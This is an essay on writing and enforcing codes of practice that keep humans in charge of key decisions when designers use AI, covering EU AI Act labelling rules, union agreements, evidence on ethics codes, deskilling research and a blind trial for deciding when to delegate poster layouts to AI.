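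The rule on text is the part of Article 50 that gives people a reason to keep control. If the hospital publishes an AI-written notice about a measles outbreak, it has to disclose that AI wrote it. The Act exempts text that has gone through human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The hospital can therefore either label the notice or have an editor review it. A busy communications office might prefer the label, because adding one takes almost no time and a review may take an hour.

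Even so, the exemption does little to guarantee that a person made the decisions. An organisation can hold the editorial responsibility, so no individual has to be named. "Human review" could cover a nurse who checks every symptom against the clinical guidance, or a manager who skims the notice. A reader of the unlabelled notice can't tell which kind of review it had.

The exemption also applies only to text. Even if the agency's creative director reviews every frame of the commercial and takes full responsibility for it, the deepfake still needs a label. Article 50's distinction makes sense because an editor can correct a false statement about measles, but reviewing a deepfake doesn't make the copied face real.

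### The code on marking and labelling

A separate code of practice explains how companies can comply with Article 50. It is voluntary, but Ashurst expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. The first draft would require providers to use more than one marking technique. They would put signed information about a file's origin in the file itself and add an imperceptible watermark. Where those might fail, they would keep fingerprints or logs to check outputs against. They would also offer a free tool for detecting AI content.

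For deployers, the draft proposed a common EU icon and two categories: fully AI-generated content, which has no authentic human input beyond prompts, and AI-assisted content, which combines human and AI input. The second category covers both removing an object from a photograph and replacing somebody's face, so viewers would learn little from it about what AI had contributed, and even less about who had made the decisions. A machine generated the London studio's facades from inputs that people had chosen, and neither category describes that well.

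The draft does reserve one decision for people, which is whether to label a deepfake or AI-written text. Deployers would need human oversight of that decision rather than automation alone. An agency could then let AI write and design an entire campaign, as long as a person supervised the labelling.

Ashurst expected a second draft in March 2026 and a final code in June, which the Commission would likely endorse, but warned that the text could change in between. Creative industries feared that the draft left basic risks unaddressed, while small developers worried about the cost. An agency preparing a campaign should take its labels from the final code, since the draft icon and categories could still change.

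### Sanctions, disputes and detection

Most rules backed by real penalties are in film and television, probably in large part because writers and actors have more bargaining power than designers. They can stop a production by striking, as both groups did in 2023. A freelance designer who refuses to accept an AI-generated logo usually loses the client to another freelancer. BIMA and RGD also depend on voluntary membership, so a severe penalty might drive away the members they most want to influence.

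The unions already have ways to handle complaints. Under the agreement between the studios and the WGA, some disputes go through a grievance procedure and arbitration, and the 2026 terms refresh the panel of arbitrators in Los Angeles and provide five in New York. SAG-AFTRA can seek damages over synthetic performers. Neither the documents that set out these procedures nor RGD's code reports a completed case about AI. The first arbitration over "significant additional value" may well determine how much effect that promise has in practice.

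A lack of reported cases would be poor evidence that people follow the rules, because most of the rules depend on information that only the people they regulate have. A client who doesn't know that a designer used AI has no reason to complain to RGD. A union learns about a training licence from the company that granted it, and the Academy learns about AI in a screenplay from the people who submitted it. The replica rules are easier to enforce, because an actor is likely to recognise their own face in a scene they never filmed.

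Several of the rules are also too new to have been tested. The current SAG-AFTRA film agreement began in July 2026, and its consent rule for dubbing starts in July 2027. The table shows what each rule restricts and what it leaves to whoever is in charge of the work.

| Rule | Date | Who must follow it | What it restricts | Sanction | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI standard of BIMA | August 2026 | Nobody; it is advice to members | Who decides: three review gates and a human lead | None stated | Who chose the inputs, and how long a review lasts |
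| Joint code of RGD, DesCan and SDGQ | 2025 | Members of the three bodies | Disclosure of AI use; tools that use creators' work without permission or fair pay | Complaint and discipline | Any design decision, if the designer is open about AI |
| WGA agreement | 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030 | Companies that have signed it | Who counts as a writer; notice of training licences | Grievance and arbitration | Which story the company makes |
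| SAG-AFTRA contract for commercials | 2025 | Producers working under it | Consent and pay for replicas; pay for synthetic performers | Extra fees for use; a claim under the contract if unpaid | The content and design of the commercial |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television agreement | 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030 | Producers working under it | Consent to replicas; synthetic performers in human roles | Arbitration, with damages that can exceed an actor's pay | Sets, costumes and everything else without a performer's likeness |
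| Oscar rules of the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences | 1 May 2026 | Films seeking an award | Credit: human performances and human-authored screenplays | Ineligibility | How far AI designs the sets, costumes and effects |
| Article 50 of the AI Act, as described by Ashurst | 2 August 2026 | Providers and deployers in the EU | Disclosure: machine-readable marks, and labels on deepfakes and some text | Fines | Whether a person or AI makes the creative choices |

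## Drafting and enforcing a code of practice

A studio that limits AI on one project can change its rules the following week, but a committee at a design body writes for members it has never met, who make everything from bank advertisements to hospital signs, and may never learn whether they comply. The committee has to decide whom the code binds, which decisions must stay with people, what evidence members must keep, who investigates, what happens after a breach and when the code expires. It can address each of these with a broad principle or a precise rule.

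### Whether codes change conduct

A code may have no effect. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company based its culture on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it based its culture on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and saw a short version of that code. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma.

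With about fifty professionals in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 27 percentage points or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. On one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular answer, compared with 50% of the others, but that gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment mainly tested what a written code adds to a general appeal.

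In a side result, none of the nineteen students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker used software to cheat emissions tests, said they would write software like that. Students who didn't mention it were more willing to. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a committee could easily attach a real case to each clause, and doing so may help.

Other studies have found that codes have an effect. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant difference. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation that pooled earlier research, found that codes, enforcement and support from top managers all improved decisions and behaviour. In the survey experiment *Effective, but not all the time*, a code worked better when the company's executive board had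 signed it, but whether its tone was positive or negative made no difference. *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents* (Kaptein, 2009) proposes that a code's effect depends partly on what it contains.

Much of this evidence concerns what people say they would do. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied what researchers did as 5,114 academic journals responded to AI writing tools. About 70% of the journals had a policy, nearly always requiring authors to disclose AI use. Signs of AI writing grew at about the same rate whether or not a journal had a policy. Most of the policies allowed AI, so the growth itself broke no rule, but few papers disclosed it. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed help from AI with writing. Two thirds of those appeared in journals with a policy, roughly what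 one would expect if the policies had made no difference.

He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some policies may have been too new to work. The disclosure rate also rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later. Still, by then there were about forty papers with statistical signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that stigma may explain why so few authors disclose. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), some authors also risk not disclosing because they know that publishers don't check carefully. Designers have the same reasons not to disclose their use of AI.

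### Broad principles and precise rules

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether specific or general rules work better. Across five studies, Mulder, Jordan and Rink (2015), in *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions*, found that specific rules led to more ethical decisions than general ones because people had less room to rationalise. But specific rules had no effect on conduct they didn't name. Hassan, Pandey and Pandey (2020), in *Should Managers Provide General or Specific Ethical Guidelines to Employees*, expected the same result but found the opposite in two experiments. Their participants used the details of specific guidelines to explain away ethical concerns.

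Mulder and colleagues found no added benefit from combining general and specific rules, perhaps because people read the general rule in light of the specific one. A committee may still want a general duty so that its investigators have something to apply when a member finds a harmful practice that no rule mentions. For members, it should write precise rules about the few decisions that matter most.

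A precise rule doesn't help if its exemptions are vague. In The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, a critic of journals' AI rules objects that some of them exempt "light editing", which has no clear boundary. A design code that exempted "minor AI assistance" would have the same problem.

### The committee's choices

A code addressed to "everyone who designs with AI" gives the professional body that issues it no power to enforce it. The International Council of Management Consulting Institutes (ICMCI) makes the principles in its *Code of Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence for the Management Consulting Profession* (2026) mandatory for individuals who hold its professional title, but only expects firms to align their policies with them. In a design agency, this arrangement would put the strictest duty on the employee, although the employer sets the deadline.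 A design body should therefore bind firms as well. The firm should be responsible for giving designers the time and authority to check the work, and the individual for the quality of the check. A member who hires a non-member should remain responsible for the result.

A code that reserves "significant creative decisions" for people would let each studio choose what is significant. A long list of decisions would soon be out of date and might include choices that software makes better, such as picking the advertisement that will get more clicks. Three entries would probably be enough to start with: what a design is for and whom it serves, whether to use somebody's likeness, and whether to release a design that could harm someone. The decision about a likeness belongs to the person it shows.

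ICMCI asks firms for documentation in proportion to the risk, which is sensible but hard to check. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (ICO), is more precise. It recommends logging reviewers' decisions, including when they override the AI and what they considered. The committee could require members to keep such a record for the reserved decisions only. If an agency's log shows no rejections in a year, its designers may be excellent, but an investigator would have good reason to look at how it reviews their work.

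If the code doesn't specify who hears complaints, the panel may consist of the accused member's friends or competitors. The code could require three people, including one from outside design and nobody who has competed with that member for a client in the past two years. The panel shouldn't wait for complaints, because clients rarely know what a studio handed over to AI. It could ask randomly chosen members for one record each. If it checked 5% of members a year, someone who always ignored the code would have a 23% chance of being checked within five years.

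Koetz (2025) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether codes and punishment reduce unethical intentions. Fines alone are unlikely to deter a breach. Suppose skipping reviews saves an agency £3,000 a year. With a 5% chance of a check, the fine would have to exceed £60,000 before skipping lost money on average, and the agency would resign from a voluntary body before paying that much. ICMCI lists sanctions from a warning or compulsory training to loss of the professional title, and allows discipline for "serious or repeated" violations. This wording gives the panel discretion, but members can't tell whether one skipped safety review is serious. A design body could specify training for a first missing record and expulsion for a false one, because random checks are useless if members invent records.

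ICMCI's code calls for periodic review but has no expiry date. Other bodies have revised theirs without one. BIMA issued a beta version of its standards in March 2025, 17 months before the current text. IMAA, an Australian body for independent media agencies, promised regular reviews when it published its AI principles in 2024 and updated them in 2026, according to Mediaweek's *IMAA updates AI guiding principles for indie agencies* (2026). A fixed expiry date, perhaps 18 months after adoption, depends less on anyone keeping a promise. Only the parts that depend on what AI can do should expire. If the whole code lapsed because the committee was too busy to renew it, members would also lose the rule that protects people's likenesses.

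### One clause in three drafts

Suppose the committee begins with a sentence that nobody could object to:

> Members must maintain human oversight of AI.

Two studios are designing emergency signs for hospitals. In the first, designers walk the corridors at night, choose the routes and draw the signs, using AI only to check spelling. In the second, an AI agent chooses the routes, draws the signs and sends them to the sign maker, while a director reads a weekly summary and can switch the agent off. Both studios can truthfully claim to maintain human oversight, so the panel could punish the second only by applying a rule that the studio had never seen.

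The committee tries again:

> A qualified person must review all AI-generated work before the client receives it.

The second studio can no longer let the agent run unattended, but the director could still open the file for twenty seconds, five minutes before the client's deadline, and call that a review. "All" covers every discarded sketch and resized picture, so honest members would spend hours reviewing harmless work. "AI-generated" leaves out a design that people drew and AI selected. ICMCI's requirement for "meaningful human review" has some of the same gaps, although its code separately advises against systems that produce too much for anyone to review properly.

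The third draft names the decision, the person, the moment and the proof:

> If AI generated or chose any part of a design, and a mistake in the design could harm someone's health, safety, finances or legal rights, a named person who did not produce the design must decide whether to release it. That person must have authority to reject it and must decide at least one working day before it goes to print or online. On the day they decide, they must record what they checked, what they left unchecked and the reasons for their decision.

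The panel can now ask the second studio for its record, and if there isn't one, the studio has broken the rule. The clause covers only release, so it wouldn't have helped the junior architect whose team left the square out of its inputs. The committee needs another clause on what a design is for, with a dated and approved statement of the problem as proof.

### Testing the clause on three members

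The committee should let a member who works alone decide on release once the client has confirmed in writing every fact that could cause harm if wrong. For example, a freelancer with no colleagues is designing a leaflet about medicine doses for a pharmacy, for £600, and used AI to draft the layout. Three hours of another designer's time at £60 an hour would take 30% of her fee, and that designer might know nothing about doses. The pharmacist knows about doses and can check the leaflet at no charge.

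An agency of 200 people could comply with the third draft by naming its managing director on every project, because she has authority to reject the work, didn't produce it, and can sign a day early. But if 30 releases a week fall under the clause and she has ten hours for them, she has 20 minutes for each, including those on subjects she doesn't understand. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, a 2026 preprint, argues that reliance on human reviewers is misplaced unless somebody quantifies their capacity relative to the volume of output. The clause should therefore require reviewers to have enough time and knowledge, and whoever sets the deadline should confirm the time in writing. An investigator can then divide the hours by the number of designs to check how long the reviewer had for each.

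The third member is running an automated campaign for a bank's loans, with 10,000 variants of one advertisement. Reading them all at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or almost nine working weeks. Someone who checks 300 variants at random and finds no faults can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, but 1% of this campaign is still 100 advertisements, any of which might show the wrong interest rate. The AI may also keep making variants after the launch, when nobody can approve them a day ahead.

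For this campaign, a person has to approve the limits instead of each variant. They can fix the interest rate, the permitted claims and the audiences, and have software compare every variant with them. The random sample then serves to catch what the software can't, such as a picture that makes a risky loan look like a gift. With these changes, the clause reads:

> (1) This clause applies if AI generated or chose any part of a design and a mistake in the design could harm someone's health, safety, finances or legal rights. (2) A named person must decide whether to release the design at least one working day before it goes to print or online. They must have the authority to reject it, and enough time and knowledge to judge it. Whoever sets the deadline must confirm the time in writing. (3) The named person must not have produced the design. A member who works alone may decide, once the client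 has confirmed in writing every fact that could cause the harm. (4) If there are too many designs to examine one by one, the named person must approve the facts, claims, images and audiences that the designs may use. Software must check every design against these limits, including designs that AI adds later. The named person must also examine at least 300 designs chosen at random, and must stop the release if any could cause the harm. (5) On the day of the decision, the named person must record what they checked, how long it took, what they left unchecked and why they decided as they did.

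The clause has grown from seven words to about 200 and still has gaps. For example, a poster that mocks psychiatric patients might harm none of the four things in the first paragraph. Experiments by Mulder and colleagues suggest that members may feel free to do whatever the clause doesn't name, so the panel would have to rely on the general duty. The sample size of 300 is also a compromise, and a bank with a bad record might deserve a larger sample.

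Before adopting the clause, the committee should show it to the people who would carry out the reviews. According to Howard, the UK's architects' regulator received 44 responses when it consulted on guidance in 2026, none from architects who had qualified in the previous five years. Junior staff could tell the committee whether anyone at their firm would dare to delay a release.

### Limits on what a body may impose

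A studio that dislikes the clause can resign from a voluntary body and keep its clients. Members may also lose small clients. If review adds £240 to a job, it makes little difference to a hospital spending £60,000 on signs, but a café owner with a £600 budget may go to a non-member. Restricting the clause to designs that could do harm exempts most small jobs.

Competition law also limits codes of practice, because the members of a professional body are often competitors and a code is an agreement between them. In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) adopted a rule against competitive bidding. Its members refused to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The US government sued in 1972. As NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025) recounts, the society argued that price competition would push engineers towards cheap designs that endangered the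 public.

The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Under the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The society was in effect arguing that competition was harmful, and the Court did not accept that defence, even for work that affects public safety. The ban also applied equally to simple and complicated projects, and to inexperienced and sophisticated clients. The Court also held that free speech did not protect the ban.

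The Court accepted that ethical norms may regulate and promote competition, and it left the society free to seek permission for a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. The ruling did not force anyone to bid. Quinn (1980), in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*, explained to fellow engineers that the society could not prohibit members from bidding if they wished to. NSPE deleted the ban, and its code now has a statement attached saying that nothing in the code prohibits price quotations or competitive bids.

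A design body would come close to NSPE's argument if it banned AI-generated work on the grounds that cheap design is bad design and clients shouldn't be able to choose it. One studio can refuse to use AI, but hundreds of competing studios take a legal risk if they agree to refuse it. A minimum fee for human review would be riskier still. The amended clause is easier to defend because it leaves members free to use AI and set their own prices, and applies only where a mistake could cause particular kinds of harm. It still raises costs, so the committee needs a lawyer who knows its own country's competition law. The committee should also be able to show that it chose the clause to prevent those harms, which would be harder if its minutes were full of worries about falling fees.

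### What can make a code bind

A body that can't force its members to comply can ask others to make compliance a condition of something designers want.

| Lever | Who applies it | What a breach can cost | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A regulator with legal powers | The right to a title or to practise | Designers in unregistered occupations |
| Procurement terms | A large buyer, such as a health service | The chance to win its work | Designers who work for other clients |
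| Client contract | The client | Payment or damages | Projects whose clients don't ask for the term |
| Insurance | The insurer | Cover, or a higher premium | Designers without insurance |
| Award eligibility | The organiser of the award | The prize | Everyone who doesn't enter |

Registration is the strongest of these for the people it covers, because they can't resign and carry on as before. It also takes the longest to create. The UK regulator for architects issues its code under an Act of Parliament, and a graphic design body would need a similar law to gain the same power.

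Procurement terms can reach designers who have never joined a professional body. If a health service put the amended clause into every tender for signs, any studio that wanted the work would have to follow it. The buyer should require compliance with the clause rather than membership of the body, which would exclude non-members who review their work just as carefully.

An insurer has money at stake and sees claims from many firms, so it could learn which checks prevent losses. But it may find it simpler to exclude AI altogether than to reward careful review, and it may not look at a firm's records until something has gone wrong. An award organiser can easily ask everyone on a shortlist for dated records. That would influence ambitious studios, but not routine work such as pharmacy leaflets, which isn't entered for prizes.

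The client contract is the best place for a body without legal powers to begin. ICMCI already encourages consulting firms to cover AI in their terms of engagement. A design body could publish the clause as a model contract term, and the hospital could hold back the last 10% of the fee until it receives the record for each emergency sign. The hospital, unlike a distant panel, knows the project exists and has a reason to read the record. But a client in a hurry can agree to drop the term, and the patients who will follow the signs have no say in the contract. The clause should therefore also stay in the code, so that a member who skips the review still has to answer to the panel.

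## Preserving design skills and revising the limits

A limit that works when a studio adopts it can stop working later for two reasons. The people it relies on may lose the skill to decide well, or AI may improve until keeping a person in the decision does more harm than good. After three years of approving AI translations, the hospital's interpreter might have become slower to spot a bad one, or the translations might have become so reliable that waiting for her approval only delays the signs. The studio needs to know which has happened, because people who have lost skill need more practice, while better AI may justify a looser limit.

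### How routine work trains judgement

A junior designer who draws the hospital's signs herself has to choose a design before she knows whether it works. She shortens a department's name, watches visitors misread it and changes it. After thirty signs, she can probably tell which names visitors will misread before anyone tests them. If AI draws the signs, she may see only the finished ones and never learn why the other versions failed.

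Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, make a similar argument about user experience (UX) design, which shapes how people use websites and apps. Sketching helps designers develop an idea, and stepping away from a problem can help them solve it. A tool that goes straight to a polished prototype gives designers less opportunity to do either.

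Shukla and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "ironies of automation". An operator who only monitors a system gets little practice at running it, yet has to take over when it fails. One of their examples is a flight crew that relied on automated settings and didn't notice that the plane was 70 miles off course. The cause could have been inattention as much as lost skill. Lost skill would probably be even harder to notice in a studio, because a weak design rarely triggers a warning.

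### Self-reports and measured skill

Shukla and colleagues studied what UX practitioners think of AI by collecting more than 120 articles by practitioners, plus 62 Reddit posts with 1,575 comments. The views were mostly favourable. The paper reports concern about losing design skills, but none of the practitioners it quotes describes losing any. They write more about having to check AI's output and defend a design to colleagues. One treats ChatGPT "as a junior UX designer", which suggests that AI might take over work that real juniors would otherwise learn from.

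In a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Ramalingam and colleagues describe this as workers progressively abandoning critical problem-solving to the machine, but a survey of this kind can't show that. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way of testing people after they have used AI, points out that such reports describe experiences and don't demonstrate a loss of skill. Someone who thinks less about a routine email because AI drafted it may be just as able to write a difficult one.

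Experiments that test people after taking AI away give better evidence, although they mostly involve maths, puzzles and programming. *Epistemic Transfer* summarises several. Bastani and colleagues found that high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in maths practice, but later worse without it than students who had never had it. An AI tutor that gave more structured help largely prevented the harm. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar code library.

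People may also give up sooner when they work without AI after using it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants who lost access to AI after twelve fraction problems then solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had worked alone throughout. Some participants who couldn't do fractions may have used AI to pass the entry check, which would exaggerate the difference, so the researchers ran a second experiment to address this.

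*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) let people ask for AI help with logic puzzles and varied what each request cost them. When help cost less, people asked for it more. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their earlier results with AI overstated what they could do alone. People who had reasoned more for themselves improved more, but because they chose how much help to take, the link between effort and improvement may partly reflect existing differences between them. Still, a studio hiring a junior based on an AI-assisted portfolio should set a short task without AI.

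All these experiments concern people who were still learning. The closest evidence on experienced professionals comes from a study of colonoscopy at several hospitals, also summarised in *Epistemic Transfer*. Doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before the hospitals introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. But the study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes at the hospitals might explain the fall. Karny and colleagues, by contrast, found that AI helped people at the time and detected no loss of skill afterwards.

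The evidence that AI can stop people from learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it weakens skills they already have. Most of the tests also took place soon after people used AI, so they don't show how long the effect lasts. For now, a studio has more reason to protect practice for junior designers than to make its senior designers draw by hand.

### Entry-level jobs

Juniors can learn from routine work only if someone hires them. According to Ramalingam and colleagues, the UK's Creative Industries Skills Audits found that AI is displacing entry-level roles and cutting off the supply of mid-level staff. Carey, Giles and Hay (2026) are more cautious in *Creative Industries Skills Audits Summary Report*, writing that some employers and industry representatives raised this as a risk, but that the audits, which surveyed more than 1,300 employers, did not explicitly examine the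 impact of AI.

Among employers with skills shortages, 42% had trouble finding people with five to ten years' experience, and 23% had trouble finding entrants. In the design sector audit in Creative PEC's *Creative Industries Skills Audits* (2026), the figures were 52% and 14%, though only 34 design employers answered that question.

AI may have increased demand for experienced designers, but it can't have caused this shortage by replacing juniors. Someone with five to ten years' experience in 2025 left education between 2015 and 2020, before today's generative tools existed. If studios stopped hiring graduates in 2025, they would begin to run short of experienced designers around 2030 and couldn't fix the shortage quickly.

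Carey and colleagues also note that junior roles are mostly missing from the occupations that employers expect to grow. This is weak evidence, because the categories often combine junior and senior roles. "Graphic and multimedia designers", which design employers most often expect to grow, includes both. Nielsen Norman Group, a UX research firm cited by Ramalingam and colleagues, does report that entry-level design jobs are increasingly scarce. A UK government skills assessment adds that many creative roles are shifting from "makers" to "directors" of AI output. Directors need to recognise good work, which designers have usually learned to do by making it.

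### What training costs and who pays

Ramalingam and colleagues recommend mentoring, structured critique, apprenticeships and some analysis without AI. A studio can follow this advice without keeping all routine work for people. Exporting forty files in the right format teaches a junior designer very little after the first few. Summarising an interview or planning a visitor's route teaches her more, because she has to make choices and can later find out whether they were good.

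She could do this work alone first and then compare it with an AI version. No experiment has tested this order on design skills, but it keeps the independent effort that accompanied improvement in the puzzle experiment. It also resembles the way chess players improved with feedback from AI analysis of their games. Every six months, the studio could give her a similar task without AI and have someone mark it without knowing who did it. Once she does it reliably, the studio can stop reserving that work for her.

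Suppose a junior designer spends four hours a week on work that AI would have finished in half an hour, and a senior designer spends an hour discussing it with her. At £20 an hour for the junior and £60 for the senior, the extra time costs £130 a week, or about £6,000 over 46 working weeks. A large agency can afford that, but a studio of three people may not be able to, and clients have little reason to pay for training that will mostly benefit later clients.

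Lack of money is already the main obstacle to training. In Creative PEC's survey, 48% of design employers said lack of funds kept them from offering more training, 22% said staff were too busy to give it, and only about 1% feared that rivals would hire the people they trained. Only 7% of design employers with skills problems were expanding trainee or apprenticeship schemes, about half the rate across the creative industries. Training inside studios would also miss many designers, since 62% of people in the sector are self-employed. A professional body could help them by running critique sessions, which cost much less than an apprenticeship.

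### The chess comparison

Chess is still the strongest case against fixed limits. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. People could still improve a program's play for years afterward, but eventually they stopped adding much.

A rule that a person must approve every move might well have improved a team's play in 2000, but today it would let a tired player overrule a program that plays far better. No one announced when human involvement stopped helping, and a team with a fixed rule would have kept losing games because of it. Ramalingam and colleagues also cite research in which human-led teams beat both the best algorithm and the best experts. But the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, so a studio can't assume its own team will be an exception.

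A limit that has stopped helping can survive because the people who wrote it benefit from it. A designer who loses work to AI can complain to the committee that sets the rules, but a café owner who would have bought a cheaper menu probably doesn't know the committee exists. If a designer charges £600 for the menu and an AI version costs £60, the owner may see that the designer's is better and still sensibly buy the AI version. Participants in Creative PEC's industry discussions reported a growing premium for "human-generated" design in some parts of the sector. If clients will pay it, human design can survive there without a rule.

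Ramalingam and colleagues reply that "design is not chess", since it has no objective result. They also argue that because new tools appear so often, a studio should keep a well-established process and fit AI into it instead of rebuilding the process around each model. This is good advice for framing but poor advice for a daylight calculation, because the reason for human control depends on the model only in the calculation.

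But some design tasks, such as that calculation, have an agreed score, and the chess comparison applies to them almost directly. Taste can also provide a rough score. If people who commission posters usually agree on which of two is better, a developer can train AI to produce the kind they choose, much as the Facebook system learned from past clicks. So the lack of an objective measure doesn't guarantee that people will always design better than AI.

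Unlike in chess, where the rules define winning, the hospital has to decide what counts as success for its signs, no matter how good the software becomes.

Recent experiments don't show how close AI is to professional designers. Ju and Aral tested people working with AI on advertising, not AI alone. Li and colleagues tested AI alone, but on stories, against non-professional writers, and with an older model that current systems might outdo. A studio has to compare AI's work with its own to find out whether its limit on AI still helps.

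### A blind comparison on real jobs

Suppose the hospital regularly orders posters for events such as blood donation days. AI proposes each layout, a designer must approve it, and the studio is considering letting AI make the choice. The studio should first write down why the limit exists, when it will review the limit and what result would change it. Reviewing every six months is reasonable for a limit that depends on what AI can do. Carey and colleagues propose repeating the skills audits every three years, which suits tracking the supply of experienced designers but is far too slow to keep up with software. The studio should review the limit sooner if there is a new model or a serious mistake.

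For each of the next 40 posters, the studio prepares two versions from the same brief. A designer has the final say on one, as now, and AI chooses the layout of the other. Nobody corrects the AI's layout or picks the best of several, because the trial would then also test the designer's judgement. Someone outside the project removes the names, puts the versions in random order and shows them to the member of hospital staff who asked for the poster. That person chooses one before learning who made it or what it cost. The orders should come from many people, since if one manager ordered 20 of the posters, the results would mostly reflect that manager's taste.

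Suppose hospital staff prefer the AI version 26 times out of 40, or 65%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of true preference rates that fit this result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.65, n is 40, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The numerator is 0.698 ± 0.155 and the denominator is 1.096, so the interval runs from 49.5% to 77.9%. It just includes 50%, so the trial doesn't quite rule out that staff like the two versions equally. If they did, one version or the other would still get at least 26 wins by chance about 8% of the time.

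One more win would have moved the whole interval above 50%. A cruder textbook formula would have done the same, giving 50.2% to 79.8% for the same 26 wins. The studio should therefore choose its method before it sees the result. If staff really prefer the AI version 65% of the time, the studio would need about 85 posters for an 80% chance of an interval wholly above 50%. By the time it has tested that many, the vendor may have replaced the model with a new one, and the results would describe software the studio can no longer use.

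But the studio may not need AI to win. If delegating saves enough money, it could decide beforehand to delegate whenever the lower end of the interval is above 40%. The 26 wins meet that standard, and 23 would have been enough. Whether the limit stays therefore depends on the threshold as well as the result. The designers may set the threshold too high, and whoever controls the budget may set it too low, so the hospital should have a say.

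An attractive poster can also give the wrong date for a vaccination clinic. If none of the 40 AI posters had such an error, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. Before delegating, the studio would need software to check every date and place against the hospital's records, whatever the staff preferred.

AI might also win the trial because the designers have got worse. If they have lost some skill by approving layouts instead of making them, loosening the limit would leave them with even less practice. The studio can check by giving AI ten briefs from before the studio used the tool and adding the old posters to the comparison. Old posters may look dated, so the studio should treat their results with some caution. If AI beats the new posters but loses to the old ones, the studio should suspect a loss of skill before it delegates anything.

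### When a decision can change class

If the studio ran the same trial to choose a patient's photograph, staff might prefer the AI's choice 26 times, or even 40. But if the patient in the chosen photograph had refused permission, the studio still couldn't use it, because the trial measured only what staff like to look at.

Responsibility works in a similar way. If AI's routes to the emergency department did better in every comparison, Joan Pryce, the site manager, would have good reason to follow its advice. The hospital would still need someone who could stop the order and explain the choice to a man who found the doors locked. A trial can change how much weight she gives to AI's proposal, but it can't transfer her responsibility to the software.

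A class should therefore change only when new evidence bears on the reason for it.

| Reason for the limit | What could loosen it | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| People make fewer mistakes | A blind trial on real jobs and a check for serious faults | Staff trusting the tool more |
| Mistakes are hard to catch | A test with planted faults that reviewers or software find | Good results on average |
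| Juniors need the practice | Juniors doing the task well without AI | AI doing it faster |
| The decision needs someone's consent | That person's agreement | Any number of wins |
| Someone must answer for the result | Little; another person with enough time and authority can take over | Any number of wins |

A decision should move toward more AI autonomy one class at a time, so that people see AI's proposals for a while before it acts without them. After a serious fault, the decision should return to a stricter class the same day, because the harm could recur during a six-month wait for a review. The return to a stricter class also needs a review date. Otherwise, a designer could still be approving every layout in 2030 because of one bad poster in 2026, long after the vendor has fixed the fault.
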